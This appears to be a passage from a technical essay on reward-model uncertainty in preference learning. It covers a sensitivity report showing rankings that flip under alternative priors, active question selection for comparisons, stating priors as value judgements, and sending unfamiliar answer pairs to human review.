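| Decision and threshold | Rank A above B if its expected score is higher, so the threshold is a difference of 0. |
| Queried region | Differences in accuracy only. Both answers in every compared pair were equally polite. |
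| Reference prior | Independent Gaussian weights with means of 0 and variances of 1, chosen for convenience. |
| Alternatives tried | Every correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. All fit the comparisons equally well. |
| Result | A leads by 0.4 under the reference prior. Its lead ranges from −0.6 to 1.4. |
| Flips found | B ranks first at any correlation above 0.2. |
| Contraction | None for politeness once accuracy is held fixed. |
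| Not tried | Other prior means, nonlinear rewards and other models of how people choose. |
| Cost | A few lines of algebra and no new comparisons. |
| Use | Don't rank answers that differ in politeness. |

The developer should choose the alternative priors before seeing which ones flip the ranking, as trial sponsors do with their priors. Someone who saw the results first could limit the correlation to between −0.1 and 0.1 and report no flips.

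For a neural reward model, the developer would name the base model in the reference entry and list other base models and seeds as the alternatives. The queried region is harder to describe. The developer could list the kinds of prompt and answer that people compared, and say how much the two answers in a pair typically differed in length, tone and the values they express. The cost entry would give the number of training runs and the computing time. For scale, Le and colleagues estimate that reproducing their whole study takes about 2,400 hours on one graphics processor.

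### Asking better questions

If the report shows that an important ranking depends on the prior, the most direct response is to collect comparisons that bear on it. Many methods pick the question that reduces uncertainty about the reward's parameters the most. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this wastes questions on parameters that have little effect on behaviour. The developer should instead choose a function $f$ that measures how similarly two rewards behave in the setting where the model will be used. The best question $Q$ then maximises

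$$\sum_{q\in Q} \frac{E_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{E_{w}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\big]},$$

where $q$ is a possible reply, and $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the current posterior. This is the average similarity that would remain between two plausible rewards after the person replies.

In the two-feature example, let $f$ be 1 if two rewards rank A and B the same way and 0 otherwise. At $\rho=0$, two randomly drawn rewards agree 55% of the time. Another question about accuracy would not change that figure, but one question about two equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of politeness would raise it to 60%. If people are nearly indifferent to politeness, 100 such questions would shrink the range of A's lead from 2 to about 0.1. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 ordinary comparisons, which suggests that these can be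 much less efficient.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method with simulated people. In one task, they learned a reward for where a robot arm should hold a spoon for a patient, then tested it on a different arm. In another, they learned a reward from comparisons of comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, then tested it on a philosophy forum. The method's rewards transferred up to 85% better than those learned from the usual information-based questions.

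The method needs a posterior to draw from, and its developers leave the extension to deep networks for future work. Its choice of questions also depends on the prior, and a correlation of 1 gives no reason to ask about politeness. Drawing $w$ and $w'$ from the posteriors of several priors could guard against this, because the method would then also choose questions to resolve disagreement between priors.

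### Defending the prior or limiting the model

Sometimes the comparisons are impossible to get, or the developer doesn't want annotators to settle the question. A company may decide that its chatbot should value honesty whatever its annotators prefer. The prior is then a value judgement, and the report should present it as one and name who made it, so that people can object to it.

Other priors rest on claims that developers can test. Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the base model's internal representations, which strengthens the influence of pretraining. The penalty raised the score of a Llama model trained on a weaker model's labels for HelpSteer3 from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. A penalty 100 times as strong gave only 58.2%, and a similarly trained Qwen model got worse on that dataset even with the weaker penalty. Such results can support or count against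 a prior on data that someone has labelled, but they can't justify it for kinds of answer that nobody has judged.

The developer can also avoid using the model outside the queried region. With a linear head on frozen embeddings, the developer can calculate how much of the difference between two answers' embeddings lies outside the span of the differences in the training comparisons, and send the pair to a person if that part is large. For neural reward models, disagreement between models built on different base models could trigger review, though it would miss errors that they all share. Human review takes time, and if reinforcement learning produces mostly unfamiliar answers, reviewers will have to judge most of them. Their judgements then provide the comparisons that the model lacked.

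Making the models agree is a poor substitute for measuring and reporting the dependence. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, find regions where two models disagree, check which one does worse on labelled validation data there, and correct it. This often brought disagreement close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive. But an unqueried region has no labels to show which model is wrong. Averaging the models or picking one would still remove the disagreement, but the resulting score would depend on the prior as much as before, and users could no longer use the disagreement to detect that.
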